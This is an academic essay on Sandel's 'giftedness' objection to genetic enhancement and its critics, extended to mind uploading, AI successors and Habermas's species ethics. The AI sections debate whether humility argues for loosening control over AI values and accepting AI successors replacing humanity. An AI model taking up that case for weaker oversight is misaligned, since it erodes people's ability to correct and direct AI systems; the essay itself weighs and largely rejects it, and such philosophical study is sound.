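May also distinguishes two kinds of parental love. Accepting love affirms the child as she is, and transforming love seeks her well-being. A parent with only accepting love becomes indulgent and eventually neglectful, while a parent with only transforming love "badgers and finally rejects". Sandel agrees that parents have a duty to help their children develop their talents. But he objects that in parents who design their children, transforming love has crowded out accepting love. He thinks their wish to control their daughter's birth disfigures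 their relation to her, even if they never tyrannise over her.

One objection is that if parents may pay for piano lessons and private tutors, they should also be allowed to pay for a gene that makes the lessons go better. Sandel concedes that the two are similar in spirit, and concludes that there is something wrong with much ordinary child-rearing too. In the debate he mentioned a Manhattan firm that charged $32,995 for two years of help with college admissions, and parents who planned their children's tennis careers before the children were born. He said the same of sport. The average offensive lineman in the Super Bowl weighed 248 pounds in 1972 and 304 pounds some thirty years later, although the league had banned steroids in the meantime. Players had put on much of the weight by eating, which Sandel finds as questionable as putting it on with drugs.

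The concession makes Sandel's position consistent, and it clears him of the suspicion that he simply dislikes the technology. But most people who recoil from designer children only mildly disapprove of pushy parents. If the parents in the embryo case share the fault of the parents who hired the $32,995 consultant, Sandel has given no reason to think they are doing something much worse.

Parents can also seek an improvement without demanding it. A mother may send her son to piano lessons and love him no less when he turns out to have no talent. She could presumably have his genes edited with the same attitude. Sandel would say that the habit of specifying traits makes this attitude harder to keep. He may be right about many parents, but he hasn't shown that this must happen.

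### Humility, responsibility and the insurance pool

Sandel calls parenthood a school for humility. Parents care more about their children than about almost anything else but can't choose what those children will be like, and this teaches parents to live with what they didn't plan. Parents who chose their children's traits would not learn this.

He also expects an explosion of responsibility. A basketball coach who today blames a player for standing in the wrong place when he misses a rebound may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel reports that on some teams players already criticise anyone who takes the field without stimulants for "playing naked". Parents would also have to answer for traits they failed to choose for their children.

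Solidarity is the most important of the three, and Sandel explains it through insurance. Suppose that one of ten people is going to lose 100 and nobody knows which. Each can expect to lose 10 on average, and if all ten pay 10 into a pool, it will hold enough to compensate the one who loses. Anyone who dislikes risk will gladly pay 10 to avoid a possible loss of 100, even if they don't care about the others. Now suppose that a genetic test reveals who will lose. The other nine no longer have a self-interested reason to stay in the pool. If they leave, the tenth can insure himself only by paying the full 100, so he bears the whole loss either way.

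Only a sense of obligation could now keep the nine in the pool. Sandel thinks the successful owe something to the badly off chiefly because talents are good fortune, so nobody is entitled to everything his talents earn in a market. He fears that people who see their advantages as chosen will forget this and come to regard those at the bottom as unfit rather than unlucky.

The insurance example supports Sandel less than it seems to, because people leave the pool after a test gives them knowledge of their risks, not control over them. If there were instead a treatment that halved everyone's risk, a payment of 5 would cover the average loss, and all ten would still want to insure. Control over our genes breaks up the pool only if it makes some people's prospects visibly better than others', or if the nine can tell the tenth that he should have had the treatment.

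In *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, Kurtulmuş (2018) uses a point from the bioethicist Allen Buchanan to argue that luck would still affect people's lives even if we had perfect control of genes. Two people with equal endowments can fare very differently, and a child's environment shapes her as well as her genes. Successful people would therefore still have been lucky, and would still have that reason to share.

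Enhanced people would also still not have designed themselves. A woman whose parents edited her as an embryo did no more to earn her intelligence than a woman who got hers by chance. If anything, her intelligence is more literally a gift, because her parents gave it to her. The philosopher Harry Brighouse, reviewing Sandel's book on the blog Crooked Timber in 2007, accepts this and puts the argument in a better form. He thinks people will come to see other people's lack of talent as somebody's responsibility. He observes that where prenatal tests and abortion are available, having a child with Down syndrome is already usually a matter of choice, even if the choice was only to decline the test. Neighbours who think a family chose its burden may be less willing to share it. This danger is real, and it doesn't depend on people taking credit for their own genes.

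The philosopher Frances Kamm answers the worry about solidarity more bluntly, arguing that if enhancement leaves fewer people badly off, fewer will need help. Hauskeller replies that for Sandel solidarity is an end, not a means. It is part of what makes life worth living, and without it we would perhaps be independent but very lonely. But it would be perverse to leave people weak or slow so that the rest of us could keep feeling solidarity with them. A better reply to Kamm is that some people will always need help, and their position could be worse if they were few and everyone else thought they had only themselves or their parents to blame.

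Some enhancements might even increase solidarity. In a comment on Brighouse's review, the philosopher Tom Hurka borrows an example from Jonathan Glover and asks what would be wrong with using genetic engineering to make people more compassionate. Sandel could object that this too would exercise mastery, but hardly that it would make people less willing to share.

### Gifts from nobody

In the Washington debate, the political theorist William Galston asked whether there can be a gift without a giver. Silver thought not, and asked to whom we are supposed to feel indebted. Sandel named God, nature and chance as possible sources of an ethic of giftedness, but said he wasn't sure whether such an ethic requires religion.

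Hauskeller answers by describing a gift as something good that we didn't earn and had no right to demand. Unlike a loan, it is ours to keep, but we ought to look after it, and it leaves us with an informal obligation that we can often meet by giving to someone else. Parents, for example, give their children far more than they will ever get back, and the children may pass some of it on to children of their own. A gift in this sense doesn't need a giver. People, including atheists, are grateful that they can see or that their children are healthy without having anyone in mind to thank. Hauskeller also argues that such impersonal gratitude is more basic than gratitude to persons, because nobody could be grateful to a friend without first being able to appreciate an undeserved good. That may be so, but a child could equally well learn what an undeserved good is by receiving one from her grandmother.

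Guy Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, thinks that the attitude makes sense only within religion. He distinguishes what is unbidden relative to somebody from what is unbidden absolutely. When a guest speaker cancels, the cancellation is unbidden for the organisers but not for the speaker, who chose it. If God exists, some agent is ultimately responsible for everything, and nothing is absolutely unbidden. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether a couple should marry, because its members trusted the lots to express God's will. If God doesn't exist, leaving something to chance means leaving it to a process without any purpose, and Kahane sees no reason to do that when we could make things better. He regards humility before an impersonal universe as superstition and gratitude to it as a kind of idolatry.

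Sandel can give up much of what Kahane attacks. A man who wins the lottery may have nobody to thank, but he knows that he did nothing to deserve the money, so it would be ridiculous for him to boast. He may also have a reason to share it. It hardly matters whether we call his attitude gratitude. But knowing that he was lucky gives him no reason to leave the money untouched, and he does nothing wrong if he invests it. A secular idea of giftedness can therefore support modesty and sharing, but it is much harder to use it to support Sandel's other conclusion, that we should hold back from changing what chance has given us.

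### Disease is unbidden too

Kass shares Sandel's doubts about enhancement but doesn't think giftedness is much help, because nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease. Hurka asks why, on Sandel's argument, we shouldn't leave broken bones to mend badly, since a lifelong limp would presumably make us humbler and more aware of luck.

Sandel answers that medicine honours nature, because healing a sick child allows her natural capacities to flourish. Hauskeller thinks Kass has confused the gifted with the merely given. Anything can be given, but only something good can be a gift, so a healthy body is a gift and malaria isn't. He allows for exceptions, such as the Parkinson's disease that the actor Michael J. Fox has described as a gift because it directed him towards what is right and good.

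This deals with malaria but not with the parents in the embryo case, who may agree that ordinary intelligence is a fine gift and still want their daughter to have more of it. To object to them, Sandel has to say which improvements damage something valuable. He accepted this in the Pew Research Center debate, where he denied that nature is inviolable, since that view would rule out surgery and hybrid corn, and said that he has to argue about each practice separately, from an account of the human goods at stake.

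The moderator, the columnist E. J. Dionne, asked Sandel to suppose that tall people live longer. Could a father who wanted a basketball player then ask for a taller son for health reasons? Sandel said it would depend on whether health was really the reason. He accepted genetic protection against disease, which he compared to vaccination, but not height sought for prestige or income. He admitted that the line is hard to draw, and said that legislators face the same difficulty when they have to tell someone's public reasons from his real ones.

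Silver cited a survey in which 70 per cent of Americans said that God should decide what genes a child gets, and only 11 per cent said the parents should. Yet 75 per cent of the same people would have given their own child genes for greater resistance to disease. Silver took this to show that people abandon the principle when their own child would benefit. Sandel's view gives no reason to fault them, because he would have accepted those genes too.

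Silver asked the harder question of what is wrong with giving his own children an advantageous gene that his neighbour's children have naturally. Sandel can't say there is anything wrong with the gene or with the life of a child who has it, so he has to find the fault in the parents' desire to supply it.

### Kamm on bad motives

In two versions of a paper on Sandel, the later being *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), Kamm considers whether a desire for mastery really motivates enhancement and whether it could make enhancement impermissible. As Kurtulmuş sets out her argument, people can want mastery in several ways. Most want it as a means. Parents who want control over a child's genes so that she will have a good life care about her good, which is something outside their own will. Others may want mastery for its own sake but also want other things, and they can still be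 glad of good things they didn't arrange. Even someone who wants only mastery may act permissibly. Kamm imagines a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely to master nature. He isn't admirable, but nobody would say that he must stop.

Sandel replied in the 2007 book that he never accused everyone who uses enhancement of this motive, or called it a sin that no good result could outweigh. He was worried about enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". He added that changing our nature to fit the world, instead of changing the world, is a deep form of disempowerment. His remarks on attention drugs in the essay illustrate this. Students who take stimulants they don't medically need are adjusting themselves to a competitive society instead of asking whether it should be so competitive.

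Kurtulmuş finds this the most promising part of Sandel's case and turns it into an argument about identity. If a pill would raise your intelligence beyond the human range but leave you preferring to think about number theory than play with your daughter, you have good reason to refuse it, because you would lose commitments that make you who you are. But an embryo has no such commitments, and Kurtulmuş admits that his argument doesn't cover future generations.

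Hauskeller defends Sandel differently. He reads Sandel as saying that enhancement is unwise rather than immoral, so he thinks Kamm is objecting to a claim Sandel never made. On this reading, enhancement harms the enhancers, who lose something that a good human life needs, even if their motives are kind. This protects Sandel from the example of the blindness researcher, but it concedes most of Kamm's case, since she was arguing that enhancement can be permissible. Hauskeller also claims that the harm always occurs, which is doubtful. Parents who edit one embryo out of concern for the child, and never think about genes again, don't seem to have lost very much.

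### Can we appreciate what we improve?

Sandel's argument depends on the claim that mastery drives out appreciation of what is given, which Buchanan denied. In a 2008 article he called lack of control an ineradicable part of the human condition and saw no danger of a "giftedness shortage" even in a world full of biomedical enhancements. Hauskeller gives two replies. First, many enthusiasts hope for complete control over nature, and if that is impossible, they lose one of their main reasons for seeking enhancement. Second, and more importantly, people may no longer be inclined to notice what they didn't choose, even if plenty of it remains.

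Hauskeller's most vivid evidence for a loss of appreciation comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who advocates enhancement. Bostrom invites us to imagine our 170th birthday and a music that "is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". This dismays Hauskeller, who argues that if Mozart is good only until something better comes along, the same will be true of the posthuman music, and we have no reason to expect more satisfaction then than now. People who are always looking for something better will think less of the good they already have.

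Kahane doesn't think mastery and appreciation are opposed. Someone who tries to produce a good result accepts a standard of goodness he didn't invent, and usually learns from the effort how much the world resists him. When we respect other people's choices, we are open to something we don't control and also respect their mastery of their own lives. Kahane agrees that a person who always gets what he wants could lose his grip on reality, like a spoiled child. But he thinks we should learn to accept what we can't change, which is different from accepting what we can change. He adds that deliberately preserving the unbidden, for instance by forbidding a technology, would itself be an exercise of mastery.

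That last point is too clever. A father who decides to stop managing his grown-up son's career is deciding how much control to have, but it would be odd to call him controlling for it. Kahane is more persuasive on the main question. Improvement and appreciation are compatible, since a pianist who works for months to play a Mozart sonata better doesn't usually think less of Mozart, or of the way she played it last year. Hauskeller describes the temperament of someone who can't enjoy anything because it might be better. Such people certainly exist, and enhancement might well produce more of them, but no one knows how many more.

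### The parents in the embryo case

None of this amounts to a case for prohibition, and Sandel is cautious about asking for one. When an audience member pressed him on policy, he said he would probably favour discouraging sex selection for non-medical reasons if it became common, though he didn't know how. He suggested that the law might let sperm banks operate but forbid them to advertise their donors' desirable traits. He called elective cosmetic surgery a small vice and raised the idea of taxing it to fund reconstructive surgery for people who can't afford it, though he wasn't sure he supported even this.

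Brighouse thinks that Sandel has identified real values and shown how enhancement threatens them, but that other values can outweigh them. If we could raise the intelligence of people in the lower part of the range, he says, the benefit to them would be worth some loss of solidarity. Similarly, the parents in the embryo case have a reason not to edit, because doing so would contribute to a harsher, more controlling society. But a single couple's contribution is small, and a real benefit to their daughter could easily outweigh it. The reason carries more weight when a legislature is deciding whether such editing should become routine.

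Sandel's charge against the parents themselves depends on their attitude to their daughter. Suppose the edit fails and she turns out to be of average intelligence. If they are delighted with her anyway, they have the accepting love he feared they would lack, and it is hard to see what he could still hold against them as parents. If they feel cheated, they have exactly the fault he described, but they would have had it even if they had left her genes alone and hired a tutor.

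## Giftedness applied to uploads and AI successors

Sandel's 2004 essay is about genes, drugs and ambitious parents, and does not mention uploading or artificial minds. But he recommends openness to the unbidden beyond parenting, "in the wider world as well", where he thinks it would help people tolerate the unexpected and restrain their impulse to control. We can therefore ask what his argument implies when people want to control a whole mind.

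### The same mind in a different medium

Suppose the woman in the copy upload speaks five languages, sings badly and loses her temper easily. If the scan is accurate and nobody changes anything afterwards, uploading changes what her mind runs on but leaves the mind itself, including these traits, as it was. She didn't choose the traits before the scan, and she hasn't chosen them by being uploaded.

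Uploading a person without editing her leaves her powers as they were, so Sandel's objection to remaking them doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to gradual uploading either, because each electronic part does only the job of the neuron it replaces. If the parts ran ten times faster than the neurons, she would gain a power she never had, and that would be enhancement.

Uploading makes enhancement easier. Someone with a mind stored in a file can alter it, see the result, and restore the saved version if she dislikes the change. When Sandel discusses memory drugs, he mentions a lawyer cramming facts for a trial and an executive eager to learn Mandarin. An upload might learn Mandarin within hours, and Sandel would have the same complaint about her as about the executive. How easy this would be is uncertain, because people could copy a mind without understanding it well enough to improve it.

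A follower of Sandel can still object to the woman's power to edit herself, even if she never uses it, because it makes her responsible for more. While she has an ordinary brain, her husband can put her temper down to her nature, but after the upload he can blame her for choosing not to change it.

This is a real drawback, but it comes from the editing, not from the computer. If a law or a technical lock prevented anyone from altering uploads, her husband would have to put up with her temper again. The same complaint would apply to people with biological brains once a pill could change temperament well enough.

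### Whether the body and death are gifts

One could reply that we receive more than talents without earning them. Hauskeller considers a healthy body a gift too, and thinks that someone who throws a gift away because it is hers to do as she likes with has misunderstood what a gift is. The copy upload looks rather like throwing the body away, because the scan destroys the woman's brain and leaves the rest of her body without a use. The gradual upload looks much less like that, because the woman loses her neurons but keeps her hands, eyes and digestion.

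Hauskeller's examples of what we can be grateful for are mostly things a body lets us do, such as seeing, tasting and walking. Suppose the upload has good cameras and a robot body and can do all of them. She has then replaced her body but kept the abilities it gave her. To object to this, a defender of giftedness has to add that the body is valuable apart from what it makes possible. Many people believe this, often for religious reasons, but nothing in Sandel's argument about talents supports it.

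Death is even harder to count among the gifts. Sandel says everyone would welcome a gene therapy that reversed the muscle loss of old age, and he sees something remedial in a drug that restores memory lost to age. He evidently doesn't think we should accept ageing because it is natural. Kass's list of nature's unwelcome gifts, which Hauskeller quotes, includes "decline and decay" as well as diseases. If doctors honour nature by curing the conditions that kill old people, it would be odd to blame them if people then stopped dying of old age.

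A defender could argue instead that death makes room for children. Suppose that uploads last for thousands of years and, to save energy, allow hardly any births. They would seldom meet anyone they hadn't already known for centuries, and few of them would become parents, an experience Sandel calls a school for humility. This argument is better than an appeal to nature because it begins from something Sandel values. But it concerns how many children a society of uploads should have, so it gives one woman little reason to refuse the procedure, and it doesn't apply to a society that welcomed children.

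### A generation made to order

The parents in the embryo case choose one of their daughter's traits, but not her sense of humour, her looks or her taste in friends. In the designed succession, engineers choose everything that affects how well their successors live, including what they want, what they enjoy and how long they last. If the successors face any hardships, it will be because somebody thought those hardships would be good for them.

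Sandel quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wrote in the late 1960s that human beings could be "the agent of transition to a whole new pitch of evolution". Sinsheimer hoped to raise people with poor genes to the highest existing level. The engineers go well beyond him, since they keep only what they like of the old design. Their project is as clear a case of hyperagency as any. Sandel ends his essay with the fear that mastery will leave us with "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". The last humans, living among minds that other humans had specified, would be closer to that condition than any parent has been.

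In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2024 series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another once there are very powerful AI systems. One of the essays, *On green*, borrows a scheme from a card game in which each of five colours stands for an outlook on life. Green is associated with nature, tradition and restraint. The essay never mentions Sandel, but it covers much of the same ground. Carlsmith argues that people don't always want more control, because many of the things they care about most, such as friendship, surfing, dancing with a partner and wonder, involve meeting something they haven't mastered. He asks, "What is love if you can design your lover?" and retells the old story in which God gives up complete control and creates beings who can turn away from him, because otherwise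 he would have nobody to love.

The question affects Shiller's assurance that the last generations would have their artificial progeny for company. If I had specified how my companion would respond to everything I said, talking to him would be like playing chess against myself. But most of the last humans wouldn't have designed their successors. They would meet them as strangers, and could find them as surprising as I find my neighbour's children. So the loss that worries Carlsmith would mainly affect the engineers. He also doubts that such losses could keep a good future from being far better than the present.

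Carlsmith thinks that choosing what sort of mind will exist can be innocent. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis warned that one generation might gain the power to fix the values of all later ones. If these "conditioners" no longer believed in an objective morality, he thought, they would be tyrants over everyone who came after them. Carlsmith replies in *On the abolition of man* by imagining a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can push the boulder towards another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to be alive. Pushing the boulder doesn't enslave Bob. He has no gun to his head, and he acts on his own reasons as much as anyone does. Breaking into Alice's house at night and rewiring her brain would be different.

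This is a good answer to Lewis, but Sandel can accept it, because he objects to the designers' hubris, not to any loss of freedom, and Bob's makers could be arrogant even if Bob is free. The example raises a different problem for Sandel. Someone who pushes the boulder because Bob's life will be better than Alice's doesn't seem arrogant. Choosing one trait for a good reason isn't a sign of hubris, and it isn't obvious why choosing a thousand traits, each for a good reason, would be.

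Sandel would say that the habit of mastery does the damage, by making people less humble and less willing to share. In the designed succession, however, the people with that habit are dying out. Their successors haven't designed anyone yet, and they owe all their talents to somebody else. The engineers could even make them modest, generous and open to the unexpected. The problems of the harsh coach and the collapsing insurance pool would then affect the last few human generations, but would affect the successors only if they began designing their own descendants. This leaves an objection to the engineers' attitude. A reader who minds that attitude mainly for its effects on society will find few such effects in this case, even though it is the most extreme form of mastery.

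### Minds that nobody ordered

The developers in the undesigned succession don't write a system's personality line by line, and they may have to get to know it as they would a person. Carlsmith complains that people who theorise about superintelligent minds tend to reduce them to a set of goals and an amount of power. He says real creatures have histories and quirks. One of his examples is ChatGPT, which began by learning to predict what people had written on the internet. A mind with that sort of background is at least partly unbidden.

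Sandel would judge the developers more harshly. His essay compares two sperm banks. Robert Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in 1980 to improve humanity's stock of genes, hoping for sperm from Nobel laureates. California Cryobank, which has no such mission, looks for tall, brown-eyed graduates with dimples because customers ask for them, and its co-founder said he would supply high-school dropouts if customers wanted them. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by the first bank should be equally troubled by the second, since both turn children into products of deliberate design. He is also unimpressed by the "genetic supermarket" that the philosopher Robert Nozick praised because no central authority would decide what future humans would be like.

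Competing AI firms resemble the supermarket. No one decides what the successors will be like as a whole, but if each firm trains its systems to be what customers want, customers will have chosen much of the result piece by piece. Only the side effects and oddities that no one asked for are unbidden, and their share of the result depends on how well the firms can control their systems. If the firms' methods became precise enough, the two successions would differ only in how many people had chosen what the successors were like.

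### Welcoming strange successors

A supporter of AI succession can use Sandel's argument in its favour. If openness to the unbidden is a virtue, people ought to extend some of it to minds they didn't expect and don't fully understand. Sandel complained that a world of parents who specify their children would be "a gated community writ large". The same could be said of a humanity that admits only minds whose values it has approved in advance. On this view, strict control over AIs' values is another case of the drive to mastery, and a humbler humanity would welcome successors it finds strange.

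The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer offers a comparison that helps the supporter. He imagines humans aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. A disease spreads that these humans could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world. We can see how much human ability is being wasted because we know what humans can do, but the ants can't see this. If some future minds were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, we might limit them in the same way without ever finding out.

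Carlsmith partly agrees. He imagines an emissary from an alien civilisation, billions of years old, who understands reality far better than we do. He thinks we should listen to it with something like the humility of children before adults, rather than merely assess its abilities and check its values against ours. But he adds that some adults are abusive, and that great intelligence doesn't make anyone good. The children he has in mind are respectful but also willing to stand up for themselves.

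The supporter is right that nobody can consistently praise openness to the unbidden and also reject a mind simply because it is strange. But this doesn't show that we should accept succession. Sandel never asked parents for openness alone, and a father who teaches his son not to torment the cat is not mastering him. Training an AI to be kind could be like that. Nor can we avoid the issue by declining to shape an AI's values. As Carlsmith points out in a note to *On green*, an AI can't be the uncaused cause of its own values, so "Either we will create their values, or some other process will." In the undesigned succession, that other process is largely commercial competition, and it is hard to see why humility should require us to defer to it.

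It is hard to say, though, how much shaping would be too much. With children, Sandel can appeal to health and natural capacities, which good parents and doctors support. An AI has neither before its training, so the line between raising a mind and manufacturing one is far less clear than it is for a child, and neither Sandel nor those who turn his argument against him have said where to draw it.

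Welcoming someone is also different from giving up one's place to them. A couple expecting an unplanned fourth child may have to put two of the others in one bedroom, but nobody thinks the parents should move out. Openness to artificial minds is likewise a reason to live decently alongside them. It gives people no reason to stop having children and, if anything, is a reason to continue, since Sandel believes that people learn this openness chiefly by bringing up children they didn't choose.

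### Keeping what we received

The best reply on Sandel's side is that gratitude includes keeping what one has received. Suppose a man's aunt leaves him an orchard and he lets it die. He never tried to improve the trees, so nobody can accuse him of a drive to mastery. He has still failed to appreciate what his aunt left him, even if his neighbour plants a better orchard on the same land. On this reply, human life is something like the orchard. People who let it end would be poor stewards, however modest they were and however good the minds that came next.

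Hauskeller provides much of the argument for this reply. He cites a poem by Voltaire that praises the man who guards what he has got, and calls such guarding "the practical appreciation of giftedness". He allows that we may cultivate a gift, but thinks this is different from leaving it behind. He also believes that Mozart would still be good in a world with better music. If so, the excellence of the successors wouldn't cancel our reason to look after what we have.

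Pfau (2024), in *Grandeur et Misère de l'Homme*, applies the language of gift directly to AI. Pfau, a literary scholar writing in a Catholic journal, describes a choice between the "loving cultivation of the gift" within our damaged nature and technologies that would replace that nature with "algorithmic and genetic counterfeits". Drawing on Augustine and Pascal, he bases this on the belief that human beings exist for a highest good beyond anything they happen to want. Readers who share this belief have a reason to resist replacement by any kind of machine. Other readers would need an argument for the word "counterfeit", because a counterfeit banknote is worthless since it only looks like money, while the successors in these cases really are conscious and live well.

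Sandel's argument contains hints of stewardship. He says that not everything in the world is open to whatever use we may want to make of it, and he regrets that people now prefer "molding" the world to "beholding" it. But his argument and the argument from stewardship can lead to different conclusions. If people stopped having children because they were busy and contented, and machines nobody planned inherited the Earth, a steward would be appalled. Sandel's argument would give no reason to object, because no one would have tried to master anything.

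Stewardship can also require a great deal of control. Carlsmith remarks that conservation like that of the northern white rhino takes a lot of effort and intervention. Only two females survive, under guard, and when the last male died in 2018, scientists rushed his remaining sperm to a laboratory. A steward of humanity might have to regulate AI very strictly or press reluctant couples to have children. Sandel would have misgivings about at least the second.

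So stewardship is a new argument that uses some of Sandel's vocabulary but needs a premise he doesn't supply. Smyth (2024) discusses the philosopher David McPherson, who once defended an "existential conservatism" that seeks to appreciate and conserve what is good in the world as it is. Smyth distinguishes an automatic version, which affirms reality as a whole, from a selective one, which affirms only the parts that are valuable. Under the automatic version we would have to cherish even malaria, so a sensible steward will choose the selective one. But she then has to show that humanity's continued existence is valuable in addition to the good lives it contains, because the successors would have good lives too.

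The steward gains little by repeating that humanity is a gift, because each of us was given only a life, not the species. People are also sometimes right to pass a gift on. Hauskeller accepts "regifting" in a footnote when the new recipient needs the thing more, and a supporter of succession could say that we would likewise be handing the world on to our heirs. The steward will answer that we can hand on the world but not humanity, because if humanity ends, no one has it any more. That is a fair answer, but it depends on humanity being worth keeping however we came by it, which is close to G. A. Cohen's view of existing valuable things in general.

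### Where this leaves the four cases

If nobody edits the mind, giftedness gives no reason to refuse the gradual upload, in which the woman also keeps most of her body. It gives almost no reason to refuse the copy upload if she survives the scan. In both cases it gives a reason to be wary of the editing that may follow, and that reason is about as strong as Sandel's reason against any other enhancement of adults.

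His argument applies more fully to the designed succession than to the embryo case it was meant for, because a species that designs its successors can't claim, as the parents could, that one couple makes little difference to the attitudes of a whole society. But the benefit is also far greater. If the successors' lives really would be much better than ours, a flaw in the engineers' attitude seems too small to decide the matter. Someone who still feels sure that the plan is wrong is probably also counting the loss of humanity, as the steward does.

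Sandel's argument gives only a weak objection to the undesigned succession, and the objection gets weaker the less anyone controlled how the AIs turned out. A consistent follower of Sandel should therefore find the undesigned succession less troubling than the designed one, although humanity ends in both.

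## Species ethics: Habermas on authorship and equal standing

Sandel criticizes the parents' attitude in the embryo case, while Habermas asks how their daughter will see herself once she is old enough to learn that other people chose some of her genes. He fears that she may find it harder to think of her life as her own and of herself as her parents' equal. He thinks a morality of equal respect might not last if enough people had this difficulty.

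### Moral and ethical questions

Habermas's argument depends on his distinction between moral questions, which are about justice, and ethical questions, which are about who we are and want to be. Whether a landlord may enter a tenant's flat without notice is a moral question, and people of any religion could in principle agree on the answer. His examples of ethical questions include how a nation should deal with the mass crimes of a former regime and how it should weigh safety against prosperity in deciding on nuclear power. Countries with different histories could reasonably answer these differently.

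A liberal state leaves citizens to answer ethical questions for themselves, and Habermas thinks philosophers should normally do the same. He thinks they can at most describe the form of a good life, and he takes his description from Kierkegaard. In a life of this form, a person looks back over a past she mostly didn't choose, regrets what she has to regret, and takes responsibility for how she goes on from there. People with very different lives, such as a nun and a banker, could both do this.

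Habermas makes an exception for ethical questions about human beings as such. People who treat one another as free and equal already assume that each is the author of her own life and that nobody is born another's subordinate. He thinks the great religions and humanist traditions roughly agree on this, though they describe human beings very differently. He calls this shared picture the ethical self-understanding of the species and holds that morality rests on it.

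In a postscript of January 2002, Habermas insists that the reasons for equal respect don't depend on any particular view of the world, so we can justify human rights without first proving the picture true. His concern is whether the people who have to live by those reasons would still be motivated to do so. A chess player who came to think that somebody else was choosing her moves would have little reason to go on playing, even though the rules were the same.

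This is why he doesn't accuse the parents of violating a right. In his view an embryo deserves protection but doesn't yet have human rights, and the adult it becomes will have all the usual ones. We also can't use moral rules to decide whether to preserve the conditions under which people take part in morality, just as we can't use the rules of chess to decide whether to play. So on page 29 Habermas says that even if his fears are right, we don't immediately have a "conclusive moral argument", only an orientation toward caution and moderation. But his conclusion on page 66, that a pluralist democracy can't legitimately turn enhancement into normal practice, needs a stronger argument than that.

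### From a grown body to a demand without a reply

Habermas starts with the everyday distinction between what has grown and what someone has made. A carpenter imposes his plan on the wood. A farmer, a doctor or even a breeder has to work with an organism that develops in its own way, and Habermas thinks this is partly why people respect living things. He objects that someone who edits an embryo to improve it treats a future person more as the carpenter treats the wood. He doesn't claim that nature is sacred, and he says his objection would disappear if people edited only themselves, or if they could painlessly undo what others had done to them before birth.

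Habermas next uses the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner's distinction between being a body and having one. A man running for a bus is his body, while a man looking at an X-ray of his knee regards the knee as something he has. According to Habermas, being a body comes first, and people learn to regard their bodies as objects only in adolescence. A girl who then discovers that someone designed part of her has a new reason to see her body as a product. He thinks she must feel at home in her body for her actions to feel like her own, and that this seems to require experiencing her body as something natural.

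He also draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who used *natality* for the fact that every birth brings someone new into the world, who can start things nobody expected. Habermas adds that a person needs something in herself that predates her upbringing, so that she can tell what she is from what others have made of her. Birth can supply this as long as no one had control over her natural beginning. If her parents chose her traits, their purposes existed before she did. He admits on page 60 that Arendt's description doesn't imply that an edited person would lose the sense of being herself.

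Finally, the hopes behind the parents' choice reach the child as expectations. She can refuse a demand that somebody puts to her and give her reasons, but she can't do this with a demand that somebody wrote into her genes before she existed. Habermas compares the designer to another player in her life who never appears on the field as an opponent.

From this he derives the two conditions that he thinks genetic design threatens, one of which is authorship. Nobody chooses their starting point, so being the author of your life can only mean being responsible for what you make of it. A boy with weak lungs can treat them as a circumstance, but Habermas thinks a designed child can't treat another person's plan for her that way, so she may feel that her life has a co-author.

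The other condition is symmetry between persons. Habermas argues that the domination found throughout societies scandalises us only because we know things could be different, and that equal respect assumes no one depends irreversibly on another person. Children depend on their parents but grow out of it. They can never reverse the fact that they owe their parents their existence, but this doesn't settle what they are like, whereas design does. The person designed can never "draw up a design for its designer".

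The symmetry condition depends partly on the complaint about authorship. Parents who bring up their daughter in Finnish permanently decide her first language. She can learn others, but she can't change her first language or choose one for her parents. Nobody thinks this makes them her superiors, so an irreversible, one-sided influence isn't enough to destroy equality. To explain why design is worse, Habermas has to return to the complaint about authorship, that the parents intended to decide what sort of person their child would be.

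### Anna, Beth and Carla

Suppose Anna learns at fifteen that her parents had a doctor edit her genes for musical talent. The edit lets her learn a piece in an afternoon, but she would rather be a vet. Beth has no special genes, but her parents gave her a violin when she was four and made her practise two hours a day. Carla has the same talent as Anna by chance, and nobody has pushed her. Beth and Carla don't care for music either.

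Carla's position is the easiest. She may think it a pity to waste her talent, but nobody gave it to her for a purpose, so she disappoints no one by not using it.

Beth has probably had the worst childhood of the three, but Habermas thinks she has an advantage over Anna, because her parents had to shape her by talking to her. They praised, coaxed and scolded her for reasons, even if she was too young to follow them. As an adult she can go back over those reasons, reject them, and free herself from what her parents did to her. Habermas thinks this sort of reflection can overcome even neurotic fixations. Anna has no such conversation to go back to, because her genetic programme is, in his word, "mute".

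If Anna had come to love music, Habermas would see no harm, because she would have taken up her parents' hopes as other children take up the family trade. His argument concerns what he calls dissonant cases, in which the child rejects the parents' intentions. He points out that no parent can rule these out beforehand.

But although Anna can't argue with her genes, she can argue with her parents. She can ask them what they were thinking, tell them they had no business doing it, and apply to veterinary school. Habermas says in the postscript that a designed child can call the designer to account and ask why he didn't choose athletic ability instead. Beth seems able to make just this kind of reply. Anna can't get rid of her talent, but neither can Carla, and Beth can't get back the two hours a day.

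Talent may be too easy an example. Habermas remarks that people identify more easily with abilities than with dispositions such as docility. If Anna's parents had edited her to be docile, she might forgive them and then wonder whether the forgiveness was her own or a result of the edit. His argument is much stronger here than it is for musical talent, because the edit could affect the capacity she would need to object to it.

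### Why not compare it with education?

Defenders of *liberal eugenics*, which leaves genetic choices to parents rather than the state, say that parents already shape their children in similar ways. In a passage Habermas quotes, the legal scholar John Robertson asks why genetic enhancement should be less legitimate than special tutors, training programmes or growth hormone. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that if genes and environment contribute about equally to our traits, attempts to change people through either deserve similar scrutiny.

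Habermas's main answer, the one about Beth, is that parents bring up a child by communicating with her. But in the postscript he considers a future tennis champion or soloist, whose parents have to begin the drill before she is old enough to accept or refuse it. If the drill's effects are as specific and irreversible as those of an edit, he says, it is open to the same criticism and so can't be used to excuse the edit.

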